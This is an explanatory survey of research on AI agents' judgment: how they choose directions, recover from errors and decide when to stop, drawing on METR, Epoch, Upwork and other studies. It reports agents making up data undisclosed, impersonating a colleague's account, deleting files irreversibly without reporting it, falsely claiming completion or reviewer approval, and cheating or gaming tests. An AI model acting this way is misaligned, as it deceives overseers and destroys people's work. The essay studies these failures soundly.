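A programmer can run a test and learn within seconds whether a change worked, but a researcher may need weeks to learn whether a line of work was worth starting. This difference affects how developers train models. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers find it harder to use when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so there is some reason to expect agents to be weaker at choosing an approach than at carrying it out.

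In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving agents a good question and letting them choose the approach. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about precisely controlling a chatbot's personality, and the other was about detecting faults in a type of neural network. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing their findings.

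The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They thought the choices of data and experiments lacked a principled basis and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The paper on personality got its best mark, 3 out of 4, for originality.

The agents' main weakness was judging how much evidence they needed before giving up an idea. They understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, but they tested their hypotheses on small datasets that they had assembled by hand or generated artificially, and they treated weak negative results as real findings. In both runs, they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, although they finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

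A supervisor might have corrected this with little effort by telling the agent, ten hours in, that its dataset was too small to reject the hypothesis. But advice alone may not be enough. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and these reviewers raised many of the objections that the authors later made. By then, the agents had enough information about what was wrong, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to the findings they already had. A person might have got further by ordering a new experiment instead of just criticizing the old one, but nobody in the study tried this.

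The evidence comes from only two papers. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some people also suspected that the results were due to a poor scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. So Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding software, and nearly all the same failures appeared.

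A test by Epoch AI helps examine what happens when an agent already knows the right approach. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics processors to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text. Epoch compared their methods with one that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had internet access.

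On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the two methods after similar amounts of time. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models overstated their results, so a person working with them would have had to check every claim.

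Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the human method but did not fully solve the task. Claude Fable 5.1 started to build the method but dropped it after several experiments went badly. In a separate experiment, Fable 5 could not match the original result even when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

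This casts some doubt on the premise that agents are weaker at direction than at execution. In Epoch's test, agents that already had the best available direction still fell short, and Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck too. But the two skills are hard to separate. Fable 5.1 had the right method and abandoned it because the early results looked bad, much as the agents in the shadow evaluations abandoned reasonable hypotheses. A person who chooses an agent's method may also have to decide how long the agent should keep trying it.

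*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a similar result in other sciences. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied a published paper, an unpublished idea for a follow-up and a list of conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 follow-ups each, in fields including quantum computing and plasma physics, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions. Meeting every condition is a demanding standard, and some of the papers may have been easy to improve. Still, having an expert choose the direction was not enough to produce a paper that met all of the expert's conditions.

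A single model can also execute well but show poor judgment. In June, Claude Mythos 5 attempted 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and solved some that no public model had solved before (METR, 2026). On a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR concluded that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

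### Problems that come with a test

On some problems, agents have chosen their own approach and beaten the best human work. Hall and Myers point out that AI is now solving very complex open problems in mathematics remarkably quickly. A person had usually chosen the question and specified it exactly, sometimes decades earlier, but the models had to choose among many approaches without knowing which, if any, would work. These results are strong evidence that agents can choose an approach, but much weaker evidence that they can find a question worth asking.

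People can check a finished mathematical proof, and they can similarly check research in which an agent tries to improve a score. *ScientistTwo* (Pfister, 2026) describes a system that takes a problem from a human expert, forms its own hypotheses and runs the experiments. Its solutions consistently outperformed the best human-made models, and AI reviewers rated its papers higher on average than papers by people. The first result matters more because performance on a dataset is a firmer standard than an AI reviewer's opinion. It shows that an agent can choose among approaches when it can measure each one.

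Other systems also choose the question. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, which produces its own research ideas, runs the experiments and writes the paper. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of review at a conference workshop. This is a real but modest achievement, since the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and the developers had entered three papers. Peer review is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

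Anthropic's automated alignment researchers show how much can depend on who chooses the measure of success. Several agents worked in parallel on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using guidance from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agents did better than a human team, as measured by how well the trained models performed. However, people had chosen both the problem and the measure, and the winning method did not carry over to a production model.

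A likely explanation is that the agents searched for whatever raised the score, and some of what they found worked only for the models and data in the test. More searching would not have revealed this, because the score would have kept going up. Someone had to decide at the start that the method should also work on production models, and include one in the test.

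## Noticing and repairing errors

A well-directed agent can still make a mistake early in a long task and build everything else on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in TheAgentCompany, the simulated software company, in which the agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking for Turner, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, and it never copied the code.

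The agent could have corrected the misdirected message in one step. But according to its record, it had already asked Turner, so waiting looked reasonable on every later turn.

Recovering from an error means detecting it, diagnosing it, and repairing both the error and anything that depends on it. A manager who saw the agent wait for 20 minutes would detect a problem without any technical knowledge. To diagnose it, someone would have to read back to the message and check who received it. The agent could then repair the error itself by resending the message and restoring the account's old name. A person may therefore need to do only one or two of these steps.

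Most failed runs give less warning than this one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 84.1% of failed runs in the software and computer-use tasks it covers ended on a step that looked correct on its own.

### How one mistake leads to others

In the half-life model, an agent is equally reliable throughout a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reliability instead falls as a run goes on. The researchers gave models a list of 100 common words, each with a number. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers marked each addition separately, so a wrong total from an earlier turn did not count as a new mistake.

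All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy then declined. Even the best of seven open models, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers and varied how many were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. One possible reason is that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a history full of mistakes may make another mistake more likely.

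Larger models handled long tasks better, but not errors in the history. These errors no longer reduced accuracy when models used thinking, which means writing out their reasoning before answering. Qwen3 models that did this were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models to check their previous answers helped much less, because the checks took up space and introduced new errors. Showing models only the most recent turns worked better than asking for checks.

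Leading models now reason before they answer, so self-conditioning in this narrow sense is probably less of a problem than it was. However, the experiment used a very simple task. The researchers also read failed runs from three older agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures looked similar, with agents repeating their earlier mistakes.

In more recent and realistic tasks, errors still come in clusters. Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other models, and used human labels to identify the wrong steps. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

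This doesn't show that the agents were conditioning on their own mistakes. Errors would cluster anyway if some tasks were harder than others, and an agent that has damaged a file will run into trouble regardless of what its record contains. The cause matters to a supervisor because correcting the first mistake prevents later ones only if they depend on it. Many apparently do, since when AI judges sorted the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones, the share of new mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

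### How well agents recover alone

After making a first mistake that annotators could identify, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they never noticed the mistake. Rahman and colleagues found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake on their own in only about one run in seven.

The difficulty varied with the kind of work. Software engineering agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors and passing tests confirmed the fixes. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. A person supervising a software engineering agent can therefore rely on tests to catch many of its mistakes. A computer-use agent has usually noticed the mistake already, so pointing it out would often add little. It needs help finding a fix or confirming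 that one has worked.

Some failures have no moment at which a supervisor could step in. In about 43% of the failed runs, the problems built up gradually and the annotators found no single turning point.

When an agent makes a clear error, the evidence against it is often already in the agent's record. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on that evidence. One agent assigned to check some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

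An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back. These results make agents look worse than they are, because the sample excludes runs in which agents repaired their mistakes and succeeded. The researchers also relied on Claude's annotations without a full human check. Even so, the failures show that detecting a problem achieves little if nobody finds its cause.

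Software can take over part of the repair. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier state and try a different path, which raised success rates in long tasks. But going back helps only if the agent then does something different. Claude judged that restoring the agents' earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agents would probably have made the same mistake again.

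Diagnosing errors is hard for AI models too. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find the first mistake in each run. The highest accuracy was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use, and accuracy fell as runs got longer. Scout, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for this purpose, did better. They also used Scout to choose among several complete attempts at the same task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, which tests computer use, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software tasks of SWE-bench. This approach requires no repair and no human time, but it needs at least one good attempt.

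Better models may not make each repair easier. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, reports that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. It also discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors and are especially bad at correcting them. If the hypothesis is right, each repair may take a supervisor more work, as METR also expects.

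### Expert feedback on freelance jobs

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, has tested how much human feedback helps AI agents. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave three agents 322 jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do. For each job, an expert freelancer wrote 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria, and a job counted as complete only if the work met all the critical and important ones. When an agent fell short, a freelancer marked the work against each criterion and explained what was wrong, and the agent tried again. Each round of feedback took about 20 minutes on average, according to VentureBeat.

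After one round, Claude Sonnet 4's completion rate rose from 39.8% to 51.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 19.9% to 32.3% and GPT-5's from 19.6% to 33.5%. The table shows completion rates by type of work for two of the models.

| Type of work | Claude alone | Claude after feedback | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, mobile and software | 68% | 84% | 53% | 63% |
| Data science and analytics | 64% | 93% | 50% | 57% |
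| Engineering and architecture | 56% | 60% | 30% | 51% |
| Writing | 51% | 61% | 14% | 31% |
| Accounting and consulting | 31% | 42% | 21% | 31% |
| Sales and marketing | 32% | 47% | 7% | 24% |
| Translation | 17% | 33% | 8% | 17% |
| Administrative support | 21% | 27% | 6% | 18% |

Feedback helped both models with every type of work. Claude gained most in data science, where there were only 14 jobs, and least in engineering, while the reverse was true for GPT-5. These figures don't clearly support VentureBeat's report that creative work responded particularly well to feedback.

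Upwork has an interest in the result because it makes money when clients hire freelancers. Upwork (2025) announced a boost of "up to 70%", which is GPT-5's gain of 14 percentage points divided by its low starting rate. In another announcement, it wrote that the findings validated its "core thesis" that people and AI will work together.

Upwork also chose simple, well-defined jobs to give the agents a reasonable chance of success. About 90% had budgets between $10 and $200, according to Upwork's description of the index, and jobs of this kind make up less than 6% of the value of work on the site. The results may not apply to longer projects, where an error has more time to spread.

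A more serious problem is that Yi and colleagues did not give the agents a second attempt without feedback, so some of the gain may have come from trying again, as they acknowledge. The agents were also very basic, with no web access, and their models are now more than a year old.

Even if the whole gain came from feedback, the study shows that detecting errors is often not enough to get them fixed. The agents received the criteria with the job, so the freelancers were mostly telling them which requirements they had missed and why. The agents still fixed only 18% to 23% of the failed jobs they tried again.

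At 20 minutes a round, each rescued job took 1.5 to 2 hours of expert time. Under the break-even rule for checkpoints, a round of feedback saves time only on jobs that would take a person longer than that to do by hand. A freelancer who could edit the work directly might have done better, since adding a missing column to a spreadsheet can be quicker than explaining what is missing.

### Help with a step and help with a whole task

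Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford found that AI could speed people up or slow them down, depending on how much of the work they gave it. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), they recorded the screens of 48 professionals doing 16 kinds of task, such as analyzing data or designing a logo, with any software they liked. Those who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't use it, while those who relied on AI for the whole task were 17.7% slower.

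When agents worked on the tasks alone, they often did poor work and rarely disclosed it, which could explain both results. One agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. It did not mention this, even in its reasoning. Someone who works with an agent like this has to find its errors themselves.

Noticing and repairing errors is fairly easy when AI has done a single step. The person sees the result immediately, knows roughly what it should look like and knows where any error came from. When AI has done the whole task, the person has to work out what it did, find the error and trace its effects through everything that followed. In the recordings, people who handed over whole tasks spent their time reviewing and debugging instead of building. Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest that this often took longer than doing the work by hand,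 and METR's trial with software developers also found a slowdown.

The sample is much too small to settle the matter. People used AI in only about 12 of the 48 recordings, for particular steps in about nine and for the whole task in about three. They also chose how to use it, and those who handed over the whole task tended to have less expertise, so they might have been slower without AI too and were probably worse at checking the results.

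In a small test from the same study, a person only had to repair the error. The agent Manus had failed a data-analysis task because it could not navigate to the right files. When a person collected the files for it, the agent produced a correct spreadsheet and finished 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The agent had visibly got stuck at the first step, so the error took almost no effort to detect and diagnose.

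### Whether people catch the errors

Human help with errors is worth less if people miss them too. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents almost every day, and several had found serious errors partly by luck. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another realized that a single faulty condition in the code had invalidated an experiment, but only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. A third confirmed that the agent had followed the plan and later found an error in the code that affected the result. We can't tell from interviews how many errors people never noticed.

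Reviewing a run also takes a lot of work. Ten of the 12 said it could take them more than an hour to make sense of one, and three typically needed at least two hours. One person whose agents ran for 5 to 30 minutes spent 30 to 60 minutes reviewing the output.

People who face this much reading take shortcuts. Suh and colleagues surveyed another 14 researchers who use agents, and 13 said they skimmed the output and concentrated on what seemed important. Only two read it from beginning to end. Seven said their agents produced more than they could fully review.

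Skimming is a poor way to find an error that looks like a correct step. If errors usually occur early, as in the runs that Claude annotated, someone short of time should probably check the plan and the first assumptions. But in the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from their runs, first mistakes were spread widely, so someone who read only the beginning would miss many of them.

Suh and colleagues developed Atlas to make reviewing easier. It displays a run as a tree that starts from the research goal and branches as the agent chooses among directions. The tree includes options the agent postponed or rejected and why it did so. A reviewer can arrange the papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings in six ways, including a table, a timeline and a graph of how they relate. The reviewer can follow a link from a finding to the decision that led to it.

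The 14 researchers each reviewed one run in Atlas and another in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer, with 20 minutes for each. The agents had worked on each run for 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items. The researchers gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for making the agent's decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the chat window, and 13 of them reported a lower workload with Atlas. Both tools gave access to the full record of the run, so Atlas seems to have made the decisions easier to find.

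These ratings don't show that people catch more errors with Atlas. Suh and colleagues did not plant errors in the runs and count how many the reviewers found, so the study gives no detection rate for the checkpoint calculation. All 14 participants felt more confident about choosing next steps with Atlas, and that confidence could have done harm if they had missed an error.

A clear display can also mislead if the record behind it is wrong. Wang, Shao and colleagues summarized agents' runs as a series of steps, which they hoped would show people where to intervene. The summaries often just repeated the user's instructions. One summary described a script for extracting data from receipts when the agent had made up the entries. A tree built from an agent's stated decisions could hide a fabrication in the same way unless the reviewer opened the underlying files, which Atlas allows.

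Some errors cannot be repaired by the time anyone reviews the run. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still counted the task as solved. An audit of all the runs found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. A person could prevent this kind of damage only by approving such actions in advance or by limiting what the agent can delete.

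## Deciding when to stop

An agent that makes no serious errors can still stop at the wrong time. Suppose a company asks an agent to make its search engine faster without changing the results. Before declaring the task finished, the agent has to know that the new version is faster and returns the same results. If a new index hasn't helped after a day, the agent has to decide whether to try a different approach. And because almost any search engine could be a little faster, someone has to decide when the likely improvement no longer justifies another day of work.

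The agent can make each decision too early or too late. It can submit the new version untested, or keep testing it long after it is ready. It can drop the index just before it would have worked, or spend a week on an index that could never work.

### How long to keep trying

Suppose an agent works in ten-hour blocks, and a person can tell after each block whether it succeeded. The agent's approach has a 50% chance of being workable. If it is workable, each block has a 40% chance of success; otherwise, every block will fail. An alternative approach has a 10% chance of succeeding in each block, however many blocks have already failed.

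The first block has a 20% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the approach is workable, and after n failures the chance that it is workable is

0.6^n / (1 + 0.6^n)

The next block's chance of success is 40% of that figure. The table's last column gives the average time from the start to the first success if the agent always switches after that many failures.

| Failures | Approach is workable | Next block succeeds | Average total time if the agent switches here |
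|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 100 hours |
| 1 | 37.5% | 15% | 90 hours |
| 2 | 26.5% | 10.6% | 86.0 hours |
| 3 | 17.8% | 7.1% | 85.6 hours |
| 5 | 7.2% | 2.9% | 90 hours |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 113 hours |

After two failures, the next block is still slightly better than the alternative, but after three it is worse, so the agent should switch. The 30 hours already spent should not affect this decision, but the failures should, because they are evidence about the approach.

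Switching a block or two early or late adds only a few hours on average. Waiting until ten failures to switch is worse than never having tried the approach, and an agent that never switched would have a 50% chance of never finishing. A supervisor can therefore help a good deal without fine judgment, just by keeping the agent from persisting far too long.

The starting estimate matters more. If the approach had a 70% chance of being workable, the agent should switch after four failures, and at 30% it should switch after one. Someone who knows the field can probably make a better estimate, so stopping at the right time depends partly on the same knowledge as giving good direction.

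Sometimes the agent should stop altogether. If success is worth 80 hours of the agent's time, a ten-hour block is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 12.5%. With that threshold, the agent should give up after two failures and not start the alternative. A person has to supply the 80-hour figure because the agent can't learn it from its own work.

### Agents that stop too early

By 2025, agents were already often stopping early. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe et al., 2025) gave agents up to 12 hours to replicate each of 20 machine learning papers. All models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either that they had replicated the whole paper or that they had met a problem they couldn't solve.

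The researchers then stopped agents from ending a run early and prompted them to work in small steps. The average score rose from 13.2% to 24.4% for OpenAI's o1 and from 2.6% to 8.5% for o3-mini, but fell from 21.0% to 16.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because the prompts changed too, these figures don't isolate the effect of working longer. More time alone seems to have helped little, since o1 reached only 26.0% with 36 hours. On a subset of the papers, o1 made most of its progress in the first hour, while people with graduate training in machine learning started slowly and overtook it after about a day.

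More recent models also stop early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with budgets of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent ended the work itself, typically after using about a third of its budget. GPT-5.5 ended 97% of its runs itself.

The agents tended to stop just after submitting a version for grading. Their last submission was their best so far only 26% of the time, compared with 47% for earlier submissions, yet 87% of the agents that stopped claimed the work was complete. To estimate how much the agents lost by stopping, Zheng and colleagues looked at runs by the same model on the same task that had similar scores when the agent stopped but kept going. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline, and 7.2 points on a second benchmark, FrontierSWE.

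The newest models use more of the time they are given than earlier models did. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 4 to 18 hours for each of 26 engineering tasks. The tasks had no passing score, so the agents had to decide when the work was good enough. GPT-6 Astra used 95% of its time on average and Claude Fable 5.2 used 86%, up from 65% for Fable 5.1.

Some models seem to pace themselves by the deadline rather than by what the task needs. Fable 5.2 stopped after 82% to 88% of the time limit, whether the researchers set the full limit or a small fraction of it. When they told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours to design an aircraft instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points, although 38 of the 48 runs with the eight-hour limit finished within four. A supervisor may therefore get better work from some agents just by announcing a later deadline. But GLM-5.3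 scored the same on the aircraft task whether the stated limit was eight hours or sixteen.

A direct request to keep working is less dependable. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to work on tasks for a full stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, but Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. On the longest request for each task, Fable typically stopped after about 30% of the requested time, though it responded more to longer requests when the work was open-ended. An agent that finishes on time may not have worked throughout. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers reviewed, the agent appeared to finish the work and then explicitly slept.

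### Agents that persist too long

Some benchmarks show the opposite pattern. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, 79% of unsolved runs ended because the agent ran out of time. Working until the time limit isn't always a mistake, since an agent making steady progress has good reason to continue.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognize a run that is going to fail. The researchers recorded runs by five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, then replayed each run to the model that had produced it. At every step, the model had to either estimate how much more budget it would need or declare the task impossible. In runs that eventually failed, models that had used 60% of the budget still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time. They generally recognized failure only in the last fifth.

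These late warnings still had some value. Ending a run when the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens (units of text a model processes) used in failed runs, but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Many of the tasks, such as box-pushing puzzles, were much shorter than a day's work, so the savings on long tasks could be quite different.

Giving up because progress has stalled can also be a mistake. In the ten-hour example, a failed block leaves nothing behind, but an agent that is improving a program keeps its earlier gains. Zheng and colleagues found that a long spell without improvement made another improvement less likely to come soon, but no smaller when it came. Its size depended on how far the run's score was below the scores other runs had reached on the same task. Even after an AutoLab run had gone 30% of its budget without improving, continuing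 it scored 6.2 points higher than starting again.

Their best stopping rule compared each run with other models' results on the same task and ended it when the expected gain became too small. With half the time budget, it scored 5 to 6 points higher than the best simple rules. Such records rarely exist for ordinary work, but an experienced person may have a rough idea of how good the result could be, and that should be a better guide than the hours since the last improvement.

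### Claims that the work is finished

When an agent stops, its report is weak evidence that the task is done. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act as advocates for patients. The agents clearly claimed completion in 717 final reports, and 32% of those claims were false. Of the runs that didn't reach every required outcome, 71% ended because the agent declared itself finished.

A claim of success deserves more suspicion when it follows repeated failure. Suppose the agent in the ten-hour example falsely reports success after 10% of its failed blocks. A report of success after the first block is then true 71% of the time. If the first two blocks fail, the agent is less likely to succeed in the third but no less likely to report success falsely, so a report of success after the third block is true only 54% of the time.

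Many false claims are probably misjudgments. Cole and colleagues asked 14 models to predict how their finished work would score on hidden test cases, and all 14 overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average. The work scored about 18 points higher on the test cases supplied with the task than on the hidden ones, but the models predicted a difference of only 5.5 points. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every supplied check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

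More checking by the agent didn't solve this. In a follow-up on two tasks, agents got an extra hour, and some were told to test every change on the supplied cases. Those agents kept more of their work unchanged but scored no better. The problem seemed to be what the checks covered. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol was supposed to speed up MicroPython, a small version of the Python programming language, but sped up the practice programs instead of the software that runs them.

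The agents were much better at choosing among their own versions, and their submissions averaged less than 2 points below their best. A person is therefore likely to add more by thinking of conditions that the tests leave out than by picking the best draft.

Other agents cheat to reach a passing result. The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents do this in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks, and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in December 2026 the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. How much a supervisor needs to check therefore depends heavily on the model.

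Small differences between models are less reliable because the test is small. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%, with an error range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts behavior other than false claims of success. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

Serious deception seems fairly rare in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Even at 2%, someone who runs 50 sessions a week would expect about one such case weekly.

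### When people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of the agent's turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or the user steps in.

Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. Newer users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every action and instead watch the work, stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also give it harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if their habits stayed the same.

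Most interruptions had little to do with ending the work. In 32% of cases, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, they stepped in because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, they had enough help to go on alone, and in another 7%, they wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude classified the reasons, so the percentages are approximate.

Claude Code also stopped to consult people, most often to offer a choice between approaches. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that an agent can sometimes tell when it needs a person, although Anthropic notes that it may not stop at the right moments.

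The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only 0.1% of turns lasted longer than around 45 minutes. We can therefore learn little from the data about how well people judge a ten-hour block of work, or whether the interruptions improved the result.

### Sunk costs, budgets and tests

People have their own problems with stopping. They often continue a task because of what they have already spent on it, which economists call the sunk-cost fallacy. In the ten-hour example, someone who can't bear to waste 30 hours of work will pay for a fourth block. People also tend to underestimate how long tasks will take, so they may expect the next block to be the last.

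None of these studies measured whether people who supervise agents make such mistakes. Delegation might help, because the agent spent the lost hours, not the supervisor. But a supervisor who chose the approach may find it harder to admit that it has failed than someone new to the work would.

One protection is to set the limit before the work starts, when there is nothing to regret. A budget can then enforce it without anyone watching. But a preset limit is better for controlling losses than for finding the right moment to stop. Zheng and colleagues set a time cap for each task based on other models' records, and these caps did no better than the best simple rules.

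Software can make some stopping decisions. When an agent quit early, restarting it and keeping the best result added 4.4 points on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. This requires an automatic score for every version. Where agent time is cheap, running two approaches at once can also remove the need to choose between them. In the ten-hour example, doing so cuts the average wait from 86 hours to 61 but uses 122 hours of agent work.

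An automatic test can determine whether a task is finished if it covers everything that matters and the agent can't game it. Both conditions are hard to meet. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found that they passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions reduced the cheating but didn't end it. A person can make a test more trustworthy by hiding some test cases from the agent, which takes effort at the start but no supervision during the run.

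Tests and budgets cannot determine what a further improvement is worth. On two of Cole and colleagues' tasks, designing concrete buildings and laying out pages, scores rose by about 9 points in the second quarter of a run and by 2 in the last. An extra hour after that added about half a point. For a large building, a slightly cheaper design could easily save more than the hour costs, while a slightly better page layout might not matter at all. A person who knows what the result is for could decide each time whether to continue, or tell the agent at the start how much an improvement is worth.

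## What people and AI achieve together

A person who knows what a result is for can direct an agent, correct its errors and tell it when to stop. But this help takes time, and some of it will be wrong. To find out whether it is worth giving, researchers need to compare what a person achieves alone, what the agent achieves alone, and what they achieve together on the same tasks.

A study with only two of these results can mislead. Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a market report alone and four hours with an agent. If the agent alone would have written an equally good report, the analyst wasted four hours. Or suppose the agent fails 70% of the time alone and only 10% of the time with the analyst's help. The help still isn't worth giving if it takes twelve hours, because the analyst can write the report alone in ten.

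Few studies measure how a person and an agent each perform alone and how they perform together. Productivity studies usually leave out the agent working alone, while researchers who build agents usually don't test a person without one. Upwork's study of freelance jobs, for example, compared agents with and without expert feedback but did not time freelancers doing the same jobs by hand.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

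The main counterexample to the complementarity argument is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they had planned to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

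Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although they had expected it to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The developers lost time even though autonomous scores gave no reason to expect it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59-minute time horizon implies that it could complete about a third of two-hour tasks alone. Under the break-even rule for checkpoints, using such an agent on these tasks saves time if each attempt takes less than about 40 minutes to review.

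The researchers examined about 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code very well, so AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex, with more than a million lines of code on average. A good change often depended on unwritten knowledge of how things were done in the project. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Finally, the developers were too optimistic about AI, which probably led them to keep using it on tasks where it slowed them down. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output.

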